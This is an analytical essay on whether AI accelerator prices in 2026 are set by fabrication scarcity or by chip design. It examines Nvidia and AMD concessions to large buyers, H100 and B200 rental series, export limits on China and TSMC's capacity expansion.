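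Google began selling TPUs to run in other companies' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* names Meta as a user. 정 (2026) reports in *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* that Morgan Stanley expects direct sales of $84 billion in 2027. That would equal about 12% of Nvidia's expected revenue, enough to give more buyers a real alternative.

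台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026) quotes chief executive Sundar Pichai as saying that Google's advanced AI research takes priority for TPUs, followed by products such as Search and YouTube, and then cloud customers. Outside buyers can credibly threaten to switch to TPUs only if they can get them.

Nvidia's investments in cloud providers may also weaken the threat from rival chips. Patel and colleagues argue that providers with Nvidia as a shareholder, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, have a strong incentive to avoid those chips. By July 2026, Google was reportedly courting such providers (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*).

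### Did OpenAI get 30% off?

Patel and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its entire Nvidia fleet before deploying any TPUs. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* presented the saving as a discount that OpenAI negotiated by threatening to switch. But just before giving the 30% figure, Patel and colleagues argued that Nvidia protects its position by "offering equity investment rather than cutting prices", since lower prices would reduce its gross margin and alarm investors.

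The 30% figure is consistent with an equity investment. In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, or $10 billion per gigawatt. TBPN Digest's *Nvidia invests $100B in OpenAI in circular deal* (2025) put the investment at about 30% of the chips' price. That implies a price of about $33 billion per gigawatt, which is within the $31–40 billion range implied by the earlier figures for Rubin racks. The December interview summary also links the 30% to an equity deal, although it mistakenly describes OpenAI as investing in Nvidia.

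Even if Nvidia had invested the full $100 billion, OpenAI would not have saved 30%, because Nvidia would have received shares in return. If Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares worth $9 billion, OpenAI gains $1 billion, or 3% of a $33 billion order. The investment is worth more than that to a company that can't raise money elsewhere.

OpenAI hadn't received this money when SemiAnalysis described the saving as already made. Days later, Fortune (2025) reported that the two companies still hadn't signed the deal. According to pq-cybarg's *The NVIDIA <-> OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, an anonymous compilation of press reports, they never signed it, and Nvidia instead put $30 billion into a later funding round of more than $110 billion. If Nvidia paid the same price per share as the other investors, it is hard to see its investment as a discount.

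It is also unclear how much TPUs influenced the plan. Peers, in *Nvidia Pays OpenAI to Buy Its Chips*, took the plan as a sign that Nvidia was anxious about competition, but Nvidia benefits whenever a customer short of cash can buy more GPUs, even if Nvidia has no rival.

Nvidia has since agreed to help OpenAI borrow. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia would guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's data centre campus in Ohio, down from about $250 billion under an earlier plan. The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI* explains that lenders were being asked to rely on Nvidia's credit because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. If the guarantee cut the interest rate on the full amount by two percentage points, OpenAI would save $2.1 billion a year. Nvidia's list prices would not change, and Nvidia would pay only if OpenAI failed to.

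### AMD's warrants as a price cut

AMD has given customers something closer to a rebate. OpenAI and Meta each have a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and they earn the shares by buying accelerators. According to AMD (2025), OpenAI gets its first shares after AMD delivers one gigawatt of accelerators, and has to buy six gigawatts to get them all. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels, the last of which is $600.

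AMD expects "double digit billions" of dollars in revenue per gigawatt. At an assumed $20 billion per gigawatt, Meta's six gigawatts would cost $120 billion. On AMD's call about the deal, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya valued the shares Meta could receive at roughly $30 billion. That would be a 25% rebate, which would lower the effective price of a $40,000 accelerator to $30,000.

| Outcome | Value of the shares | Rebate on $120 billion |
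|---|---|---|
| Meta earns no shares | $0 | 0% |
| Arya's estimate | $30 billion | 25% |
| Meta earns all the shares and AMD trades at $600 | $96 billion | 80% |

The 25% is only a rough average of very different outcomes. Arya's $30 billion works out to about $190 a share for 160 million shares, but at that share price Meta would not qualify for all of them. Ignoring partial awards and the delay, a slightly less than one-in-three chance of a $96 billion payout would make the warrant worth $30 billion. Neither customer had earned any shares by 27 June 2026, according to AMD's quarterly report (2026).

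AMD's other shareholders bear the cost of the rebate, because each warrant would add almost 10% to the number of shares. 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) notes that Meta still pays the full invoice and that the warrants don't affect AMD's cash flow or adjusted profit. Invoice prices therefore don't reflect the rebate.

Arya asked why AMD had to give away a tenth of the company if its product was so good, and whether every customer would now want the same. Chief executive Lisa Su replied that few customers were as large as Meta, and that AMD would gain more mature software as well as sales. This supports the view that design and software matter, since AMD was paying large customers to help it catch up. It doesn't suggest that smaller customers will get similar terms.

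### The reply from the capacity side

A discount for one large buyer does not necessarily lower the market price. In the earlier example, with 1,500 accelerators and a market price of $125,000, suppose one AI company accounts for a fifth of demand at every price and then gets a 30% discount.

| | AI company buys | AI company pays | Others buy | Others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 300 | $125,000 | 1,200 | $125,000 |
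| Discount on the same order | 300 | $87,500 | 1,200 | $125,000 |
| Discount on any quantity | 450 | $87,500 | 1,050 | $134,400 |

If the company's order stays the same, the discount moves about $11 million from the seller to the company, and nobody else is affected. If the company can buy as many as it wants at the lower price, it buys 150 accelerators that would have gone to other buyers, and those buyers pay more. The average price across all sales still falls by about 4%, so a lower average doesn't prove that most buyers are better off.

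Investments and guarantees can have the same effect, even when they help small companies, because they let a customer buy accelerators it couldn't otherwise afford. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, say that Nvidia supports its customers' debt to broaden access to computing. If the factories can't make more chips, better access for one group means less for another or a higher price.

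AMD's experience fits this reply. In November 2026, AMD said that demand exceeded supply and that wafers, substrates, HBM and packaging limited its growth. Its rebates may have helped it win customers and order more capacity in advance, but they could not increase the supply of accelerators once those inputs ran short.

In September 2026, a token still cost less on TPUs than on GPUs. If anyone could buy TPUs and use them as easily as GPUs, buyers would bid up their price until a token cost about the same on both. The gap therefore implies that many GPU buyers either couldn't get TPUs or couldn't easily use them. For those buyers, the TPU puts little pressure on Nvidia's price.

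Google and Anthropic do pay less for computing, and they keep money that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. Design therefore affects who collects the scarcity rent, even if it doesn't reduce the total.

### How to recognise a general fall

The best evidence would be the prices paid by customers with no special bargaining power. If TPUs are forcing Nvidia to compete for everyone, a company that buys a few thousand GPUs should pay less than it did a year earlier for the same model on the same terms. If only the ten or so companies that can use TPUs pay less, the discounts are mostly a transfer to them. Google planned to release software in October 2026 that makes TPUs easier to use with PyTorch, a common programming tool for AI. If GPU prices then fell for the customers who gained most from the software, but fell less or not at all for others, that would point to competition rather than a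 general easing of supply.

The comparison has to use prices after all concessions, which means subtracting the value of any warrants or loan guarantee and any amount by which a supplier overpaid for a customer's shares. Nvidia's gross margin hardly moved while Google began selling TPUs, but that doesn't show whether buyers paid less after concessions, because investments don't reduce gross margin. According to Wallstreetcn's *SemiAnalysis in-depth interpretation of TPU* (2025), Nvidia said it had invested $4.7 billion in private companies in the first three quarters of its 2026 fiscal year, or 3% of revenue. Even if all of that had been a disguised discount, it would have lowered Nvidia's average price by only 3%. The later $30 billion for OpenAI equals more than a third of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, so analysts can no longer ignore such investments when they estimate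 what buyers pay.

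## What do price movements show?

Nvidia's flagship GPU costs almost ten times as much as it did in 2016, but a given amount of computing costs far less. The rent on an H100 fell by nearly half between early 2023 and October 2025, then recovered about half of that loss by April 2026. The capacity view better explains the swings in rents, while the design view better explains the long fall in the price of computing.

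### Launch prices

The table below uses Epoch AI's release prices for the P100 and H100 and the earlier estimates for the B200 and Rubin. Peak speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, which the P100 doesn't support.

| GPU | Year | Price | Peak petaFLOPS (FP8) | Price per petaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | $5,700 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | $34,000 | 2.0 | $17,000 |
| B200 | 2024 | about $35,000 | 4.5 | $7,800 |
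| Rubin | 2026 | about $55,000 | 16.7 | $3,300 |

Launch prices rose about 35% a year from the P100 to the H100, barely changed with Blackwell, and then rose by more than half with Rubin. Blackwell's nearly unchanged price is surprising because packaging became scarce between the H100's launch and the B200's. The B200 also has two large processor dies where the H100 has one, and 192 GB of HBM instead of 80 GB, so Nvidia charged about half as much per die and less than half as much per gigabyte of HBM as it had before the shortage.

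The next price change was in the opposite direction. Dividing Wccftech's figure for the GPUs in a B300 rack by 72 gives about $35,000 each. Rubin has the same amount of HBM as the B300 and also uses two large dies, yet it costs about $20,000 more. It is much faster, and its wafers and memory are more expensive, so an increase would be expected under either view.

The table mixes different kinds of prices. The release prices come from Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* database, which draws on sources such as news coverage and hardware price archives. Morgan Stanley's $55,000 for Rubin is what large cloud companies pay for bulk orders. Bulk buyers usually pay less, so the table probably understates the increase.

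Adding system prices would make the record worse. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper on running AI models on old GPUs, cites a quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s. That is $75,000 per GPU, but it includes networking and the rest of the system. Rack prices also vary by source. A source told Tom's Hardware that a GB300 rack cost $6–6.5 million, whereas Morgan Stanley estimates about $4 million. Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million for a Rubin rack is therefore an increase of anywhere from 20% to 95%, depending on which GB300 figure is right.

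### The price of computing

From the H100 to Rubin, the price per petaFLOPS fell by 81% even though the price of the GPU rose by 62%. The price per petaFLOPS fell by more than half with each generation, during years when at least one important input was always in short supply. The shortages may have kept computing more expensive than it would otherwise have been, but they didn't stop it from getting cheaper.

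How fast computation gets cheaper depends on the measure. Epoch AI reports a seventeenfold gain in computation per dollar over the six years from the P100 to the H100, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. According to the same overview, performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years across chip generations, which would be only a fivefold gain over the same period.

Part of the difference probably comes from number formats. A chip that costs six times as much and does seventeen times as much work per dollar must be about a hundred times as fast, which is close to the ratio between the H100's speed with 8-bit numbers and the P100's with 16-bit numbers. Halving the precision roughly doubles the speed, so at equal precision the gain in work per dollar would be eight or nine times. Epoch AI thinks chipmakers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025.

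Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by using 32-bit arithmetic throughout, and it adjusts prices for inflation. But AI training mostly uses lower precision, so the series can miss improvements that matter to AI companies. It also counts only the purchase price, not electricity, cooling or buildings.

Peak speed can understate progress too. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that engineering samples of a Rubin rack delivered five times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack when running the language model DeepSeek R1. The table implies a gain of only 2.4 times from the B200 to Rubin. Some of the gap may come from Rubin's faster memory, which peak arithmetic speed doesn't measure. The result is for one model on engineering samples, but Ibarra and colleagues expect Rubin's lead to grow as its software matures.

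### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis publishes two price series for the H100, both in dollars per GPU-hour. One covers one-year contracts, and the other combines many kinds of price.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 2.70–3.40 | 3.05 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.65–3.30 | 2.98 | 6.62 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.50–3.10 | 2.80 | 5.78 |
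| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.90–2.10 | 2.00 | 3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.80–2.10 | 1.95 | 3.34 |
| October 2025 | 1.45–1.95 | 1.70 | 2.84 |
| January 2026 | 1.50–2.05 | 1.78 | 2.82 |
| March 2026 | 2.00–2.70 | 2.35 | 2.80 |
| April 2026 | 2.10–2.70 | 2.40 | – |

For the contract series, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers every month and reports the middle half of their answers. It checks the answers against transaction data and deals it helps arrange. Most GPU rental takes place under private contracts of six months or longer, so a survey is probably the best way to find out what customers pay. But outsiders can't check the answers, and SemiAnalysis sells data and advice to companies in this market.

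The composite blends these survey results with posted prices and gives the largest cloud providers more weight. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell by four cents while contract rents rose by 38%.

A possible reason, based on SemiAnalysis' own description of the market, is that providers seldom change the fixed price they set for on-demand GPUs, which customers rent without a contract. When demand rises, the GPUs are rented out first and the price rises later, if at all. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, so new customers could not rent them at the posted price. The composite also rejects sudden jumps and carries old prices forward for a while, which keeps out bad data but could delay a real change. An analyst who looked only at the composite would have missed the shortage of early 2026.

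Posted prices also vary widely. *Spotlight* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to train image models, found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft charged an average of $10.08 an hour for an on-demand H100 in June 2026. Their spot price, for spare capacity that the provider can take back, averaged $2.87. *AquiLLM* (2026), which evaluates AI tools for scientific research, found specialist GPU clouds listing the H100 at about $2–3.50 in September. Amazon's on-demand price was $6.88 in both papers, unchanged between June and September.

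In mid-October, the median advertised rent for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, 29% above an index of actual transactions at specialist clouds, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The advertised median came from only 36 listings.

When prices are this far apart, a careless choice of starting point can create a trend. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports a 64% fall from a peak of $8 in late 2024, when SemiAnalysis' composite was only $3.91. The article also cites an index from the data company Silicon Data that fell 23%, from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, which is close to the fall in SemiAnalysis' composite over the same months.

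The two firms also agree that rents recovered. In theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li says that rents for all chips fell in 2025, but that on-demand rents at specialist clouds for the A100, H100 and B200 have risen 15–20% since January 2026. The direction of each swing is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

### Why the rent on an old GPU can rise

Owners of old H100s have already paid for them, so they are better off renting them out at any price above their running cost, whatever a wafer costs today. The rent depends on what the computing is worth to customers and what they could use instead.

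If new GPUs are easy to get, their rental price limits how much customers will pay to rent old ones. SemiAnalysis' composite rental price for the B200 was $3.68 in April 2026. A B200's peak speed is about 2.3 times an H100's, so a customer who could choose freely between them would pay no more than about $1.60 for an H100. One-year H100 contracts cost around $2.40, about 50% more.

Some of those customers may have preferred the H100, which SemiAnalysis says can still be the cheapest option for certain kinds of training. But SemiAnalysis also reports that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Many were probably renting H100s because they couldn't get anything newer.

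When the new GPUs are sold out, rents can rise until some customers decide the computing isn't worth the price. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents would have to rise a long way before users cut back. This estimate relies on the firm's own enthusiastic use of AI coding tools, but rents depend on the least eager customers, who may get much less from each GPU. Still, demand was clearly growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later.

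Memory prices also affected old GPUs indirectly. In January, according to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised AI server prices by much more than their own costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled purchases. Customers who would have rented those new GPUs had to compete for existing ones.

But more expensive servers can't account for the whole increase. *DumpsterCluster*'s figure of $75,000 per B200 works out to $1.71 an hour over five years of continuous use. If server prices rose 25%, B200 rents would have to rise by 43 cents an hour to cover it, or 19 cents for the computing power of one H100. H100 contract rents actually rose by 65 cents from October to March. Server prices would have had to rise about 86% to explain all of that.

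### Supply or demand?

In 2023, the first of three periods, packaging and HBM were in short supply and a one-year H100 contract cost about $3 an hour. The purchase price rose as well, although *AI Token Futures Market* reports speculative hoarding, so some of the demand came from buyers who didn't need the computing. This period fits both views, because factories couldn't keep up with a sudden surge in demand and Nvidia had hardly any competition.

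The second period is more informative. Contract rents fell by 39% from the first quarter of 2024 to October 2025, even though wafers didn't get cheaper and packaging lines were almost full until early 2025. A shortage keeps prices above cost, but prices can still fall while factories are full if the factories are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. In the earlier numerical example, increasing the supply of wafers from 50 to 60 lowers the price from $125,000 to $110,000, although every wafer is still in use.

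The timing of the fall in H100 rents doesn't fit very well with the argument, which supporters of the design view could make, that Blackwell made the H100 less attractive. More than three-quarters of the fall in contract rents from early 2023 to October 2025 had happened by the fourth quarter of 2024, before Blackwell was shipping in large numbers. Customers signing one-year contracts in late 2024 knew that better GPUs were coming, so Blackwell may have lowered rents somewhat in advance. But when it arrived in volume, H100 rents held up better than the industry had expected.

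Rents rose again in the third period, starting in early 2026. A rough calculation, with ε again the percentage by which demand falls for each 1% rise in price, shows how much demand must have changed:

$$\frac{D_2}{D_1} = \frac{Q_2}{Q_1}\left(\frac{P_2}{P_1}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

where Q is the amount of computing in use, P is the rent, and D is the amount customers would want if the rent had stayed the same. The table assumes that the total amount of computing, like the amount added each quarter, doubles every nine months.

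| | Early 2024 to October 2025 | October 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 months | 6 months |
| Change in contract rent | −39% | +41% |
| Growth in supply | 4.7 times | 1.6 times |
| Growth in demand if ε is 0.5 | 3.6 times | 1.9 times |
| Growth in demand if ε is 1 | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| Growth in demand per six months | 37–47% | 89–124% |

On these assumptions, demand grew at least about twice as fast in the later period. Supply may have grown more slowly than assumed, since some companies were delaying new servers in early 2026. But even if it grew by only 30% in those six months, demand would have grown by 54–84%, still faster than before. A bigger weakness is that the calculation treats the H100's rent as the price of all AI computing.

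So the rise in 2026 came mainly from demand. This is consistent with the capacity view, because a surge in demand raises prices only if supply can't keep up. But the first few months of the rise are weak evidence for that view. Accelerators take about four months to make, so rents would have jumped for a while even if factories had plenty of room to expand.

Rents that stay high for longer are better evidence. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports Silicon Data figures showing that spot rents for the B200 were 28% higher in November 2026 than in May. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. This extra supply from Nvidia's main rival may have kept GPU rents from rising further, but it wasn't enough to bring them down.

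The B200's rental price rose much more than the H100's and A100's. Scarcity can explain why all three went up during 2026. The difference in the size of the increases is more likely to come from design, because newer GPUs have more memory and can run the largest models more cheaply.

Silicon Data's figures for longer contracts suggest that customers expected most of the increase in rents to disappear within a year or so. Between May and November, 12-month rents rose by 22%, but 24-month rents rose by only 14%. If a 24-month rent is the average of the rents for its two years, the second year's rent rose by only about 6%. However, longer contracts may also have been cheaper because GPUs lose value with age.

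### The price cuts of November 2026

By late November some GPU rents were falling. According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to about 35%. Anthropic reportedly planned to let its contract for about 50,000 H200s expire. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass servers they had rented on to others.

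These reports don't necessarily contradict Silicon Data's 28% increase. An average for November would include only a few days of the lower prices, and SpaceX had been charging far more than most. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its price from $15.50 to about $11, presumably per GPU-hour. Even the lower price is about three times SemiAnalysis' B200 composite from April.

Fifty thousand H200s are a small share of the total supply. They have about as much computing power as 50,000 H100s, equal to 2.5% of the TPU computing power that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter. But in March, SemiAnalysis struggled to find even 64 Hopper GPUs to rent, and 50,000 is almost 800 times as many. Because most GPUs are tied up in long contracts, one large customer can greatly affect the market for the few that are left. A sharp rise or fall in short-term rents is therefore weak evidence of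 an equally large change in the overall scarcity of computing.

### China as a second test

China has a major accelerator designer, Huawei, but limited access to the best factories. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators. The United States and its allies restrict exports of EUV machines, logic dies and HBM to China. Without EUV, SMIC has to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which uses more machine time per wafer and creates more chances for defects.

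SMIC doesn't publish its yields for Ascend chips, but yield could easily limit Huawei's output, since a foundry with half the yield needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of accelerators.

According to Epoch AI, Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of the world's AI chips in 2025. It also estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of that year, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing, which implies a total of around 2 million H100 equivalents, as much as Broadcom shipped in TPUs in a single quarter of 2026.

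Huawei's position shows that a company with its own accelerator design can still be unable to supply its home market. Export controls had weakened Nvidia, its strongest competitor there, but Chinese companies still turned to smugglers on a large scale. The implications for prices are less clear. Smuggling is risky, so buyers in China presumably pay more for an Nvidia GPU than buyers elsewhere. They might do so because Huawei can't make enough accelerators, as the capacity view predicts, or because Nvidia's GPUs and software are better, as the design view predicts.

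The quantities alone are consistent with either explanation, but prices per unit of computing inside China could distinguish between them. If fabrication is the main problem, Huawei should be able to sell every Ascend at a high price, not far below that of a smuggled GPU with the same computing power. If design is the main problem, Ascends should sell at a large discount or go unsold while smuggled GPUs stay expensive. However, smugglers don't publish their prices, and Huawei's prices may reflect government policy as well as demand.

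New American limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may also provide a test outside China. Parekh argues that the limits could leave more computing for American customers in the short term. Because they remove some buyers without changing any accelerator's design, a resulting fall in rents elsewhere would support the view that scarcity had been holding rents up. SpaceX's cut came at about the right time, but so did the news about Anthropic's H200s, so the effects of the limits and the news are hard to separate.

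### Which view predicts which facts?

| Observation | View that predicts it |
|---|---|
| H100 rents rose about 40% from October 2025 to April 2026 | Capacity |
| A100, H100 and B200 rents all rose in 2026 | Capacity |
| Most of the fall in H100 rents came before Blackwell shipped in volume | Capacity, if output grew faster than demand |
| The price per petaFLOPS fell 81% from the H100 to Rubin | Design |
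| B200 rents rose more than H100 rents in 2026 | Design |
| H100 prices were high in 2023 | Both |
| Rubin costs over half as much again as the B300 | Both |
| Smugglers supplied about a third of China's AI computing | Both |
| The B200 launched at about the same price as the H100 | Neither |

The rise in H100 rents is the best evidence for the capacity view. The H100 didn't improve in 2026, and customers had more alternatives to it than in 2023. If only design and software set the price, the rent should have been lower.

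The B200's launch price fits neither view, since the B200 was a much better GPU than the H100 and used more of the scarce inputs. The most likely explanation is that Nvidia charges less than it could at launch, as the queues for its GPUs also suggest. Rents on short contracts adjust within weeks or months, so they are better evidence of scarcity than launch prices, which Nvidia may hold steady for a whole generation.

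## Will new capacity bring prices down?

New factories probably won't end the shortage of advanced wafers before 2028. TSMC is spending about twice as much as it did in 2024, but today's spending adds very little to next year's output. Rental prices for accelerators could fall sooner, as they did in 2024 and 2025, if the supply of computing grows faster than demand.

### Why supply responds slowly

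A new factory takes two to three years to build. TSMC has to secure power and water for the site, put up the building and finish the cleanroom, a hall where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Then it installs and tests the machines, and output rises gradually.

A new factory can take many months to reach volume production after its building is complete. According to 张, the building for TSMC's second Arizona factory was complete by October 2026 and TSMC was installing machines, but the company doesn't expect volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Packaging and the other remaining steps take about four months, so the first accelerators with dies from the factory would ship around the end of 2027.

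Introducing a new node takes much longer than expanding an existing one. On TSMC's July call, Wei said that developing a technology such as A14, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years. TSMC has already developed N3, so it only has to add capacity.

The supply of EUV machines from ASML is another limit. In July TSMC said it didn't foresee bottlenecks in its expansion because it plans with its toolmakers well in advance, but by October it called tool supply tight. AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call, adds that tool prices were rising, so part of TSMC's extra spending covers higher prices for the same machines. An analyst on the July call mentioned that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity for 2028, but those machines would still need to be installed and tested before they produced any wafers.

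The fastest way to get more N3 wafers is to convert N5 lines, which TSMC is doing in Taiwan. It is also shifting some work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. But Blackwell GPUs are made on the N5 family, so every converted line makes it harder to produce more of them. The conversions don't seem to have reduced N5 output much so far. If wafers still make up 85% of TSMC's revenue, N5 brought in about $11 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up slightly from three quarters earlier. N3 revenue rose from $8 billion to about $13 billion over the same period, although higher prices may account for some of the increase.

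### What TSMC plans to build

The table compares TSMC's capital spending with its revenue. Figures up to 2024 come from its annual accounts, the 2025 figure from Longport, and the later ones from 张. The last row gives forecasts by Goldman Sachs, UBS and a Bloomberg survey, because TSMC has declined to give a number for 2027.

| Year | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | 48% |
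| 2023 | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | 33% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | 34–36% |
| 2027 (analysts' forecasts) | $75–90 billion | – |

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity to a node that has reached its planned size, but it is making an exception for N3. Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs* describes an earlier plan for three more factories, and in October TSMC added a fourth.

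| N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. That should help accelerator designers who use N3, because phone makers that move to N2 free up N3 capacity.

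In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more factories. The factories will make wafers at N2 and newer nodes and do advanced packaging. Wei gave no schedule and said the timing would depend on the market, so TSMC can slow down if demand weakens.

Packaging capacity can expand faster, partly because it doesn't need EUV machines. If TSMC reaches its target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, capacity will have more than tripled in two years. TSMC is putting 10–20% of its 2026 budget, or $6–13 billion, into packaging, testing, mask-making and similar work. StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* puts advanced packaging at slightly more than 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, with a share in the low teens expected for 2026. Since total revenue is growing 44%, packaging revenue should rise by well over 50%. AlphaSense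 also mentions a packaging deal with the American foundry GlobalFoundries.

### Tight wafers, cheaper computing?

Reports of the October call disagree about 2027. According to 박, TSMC expects supply to be tighter than in 2026. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that Wei was more cautious, saying that customers kept raising their requests and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow. Neither account suggests that TSMC expects the shortage to end in 2027.

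These forecasts depend on demand continuing to grow. On the earlier estimates, TSMC's N3 output will rise by about a third in 2027 and its N2 output will double. If demand for N3 and newer nodes is now 40% above supply and does not grow, the added output would come close to filling the gap. The 40% is only an illustration, since Wei gave no figure for the gap in July.

A queue for wafers also doesn't mean that computing will get more expensive. Epoch AI found that new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year. If the total in use keeps growing at that rate, rents should fall unless demand grows faster. By the rough calculation in the previous section, demand roughly doubled each year between early 2024 and October 2025, and rents fell. Over the next six months, demand grew at a rate of 3.6 to 5 times a year, and rents rose.

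Growing the supply of AI computing by 2.5 times in 2027 looks achievable. By a rough estimate, the number of N3 wafers going to AI will grow 1.9 times, from 1.1 million in 2026 to 2.1 million in 2027, so each wafer would have to provide about 30% more computing. A wafer of Rubins provides about 210 petaFLOPS at peak, compared with about 85 for a wafer of B200s. Much of the new supply in 2027 will therefore come from better designs, and the rent on a given amount of computing could fall while TSMC is still turning customers away.

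### Double ordering

TSMC can't add up its customers' forecasts and build that much capacity. Wei meant this when he said that the customers' truths, added together, are "not a truth". Suppose cloud companies will buy two million accelerators in a year, and three designers each expect to win half of those sales. Each forecast is reasonable, but together the designers ask TSMC for enough wafers to make three million accelerators, a million more than cloud companies will buy.

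Double ordering makes the excess larger. A cloud company worried about late deliveries may order GPUs from Nvidia and similar accelerators from AMD, intending to cancel whichever arrives second. Both designers then order wafers for one purchase. Designers can't easily place duplicate orders with two foundries, so the duplicates mostly start with the designers' customers. TSMC therefore has good reason to talk to cloud companies as well as designers.

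Rationing encourages customers to inflate their orders even if they use only one supplier. Suppose designers need 1,000 wafers in total, the foundry can make 600, and it fills the same share of every order. Each designer gets 60% of what it asks for. If they all order more to make up for this, total orders rise to 1,667 wafers and the foundry can fill only 36% of them. Nobody gets more wafers than before, but demand looks two-thirds larger. A foundry that believed these orders and built 1,667 wafers of capacity would leave 40% of it idle.

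Supply-chain researchers call this shortage gaming. It also explains why orders can collapse quickly. Once the foundry can make 1,000 wafers, customers no longer have to exaggerate their orders, and they cancel orders for 667 wafers even though their real needs haven't changed.

TSMC's checks on data centres, and the prepayments it reportedly asks of some customers, should reduce this problem but can't remove it. A cloud company with a finished building and plenty of power may still misjudge how much computing its customers will want.

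### Has TSMC built too little?

The case against TSMC rests mostly on its capital spending in 2023 and 2024. Factories take two to three years to build, so TSMC would have had to start spending then to supply most of the wafers missing in 2026. Its spending fell in both years, even though customers' use of CoWoS wafers roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024. SemiAnalysis makes the same comparison, noting that TSMC didn't pass its earlier spending peak until 2025.

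On the July call, Sunny Lin of UBS told TSMC it was essential to show more determination to expand. JPMorgan's Gokul Hariharan suggested that prolonged undersupply was not really desirable for a market leader.

TSMC told investors in October that capacity across its whole business had historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. Yet its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that wafer shipments rose 16% in 2025, from 12.9 million to 15.0 million. Shipments probably grew faster than capacity because some lines had been partly idle. Once those lines are full, output can grow only as fast as capacity. Single-digit growth can still add many advanced wafers, since 7% of 15 million is about a million and TSMC plans to put most of its new capacity into advanced nodes.

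TSMC had good reason to limit its spending in 2023, when it had spare N5 capacity. It had less reason to do so in 2024, when it spent slightly less than the year before even though demand for accelerators was plainly growing fast.

TSMC also loses less from a shortage than its customers do. Let p be the chance that a customer will need an extra wafer of capacity, P the price of the wafer, c the cost of processing it, and k the cost of the machines and buildings per wafer. Building pays if

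$$p\,(P - c) > k$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that P is $20,000, c is $4,000 and k is $8,000. TSMC should then build only if the chance of using the capacity is above 50%. If it charged $40,000, that threshold would fall to 22%. Holding down its prices therefore gives TSMC less reason to build for demand that may not appear.

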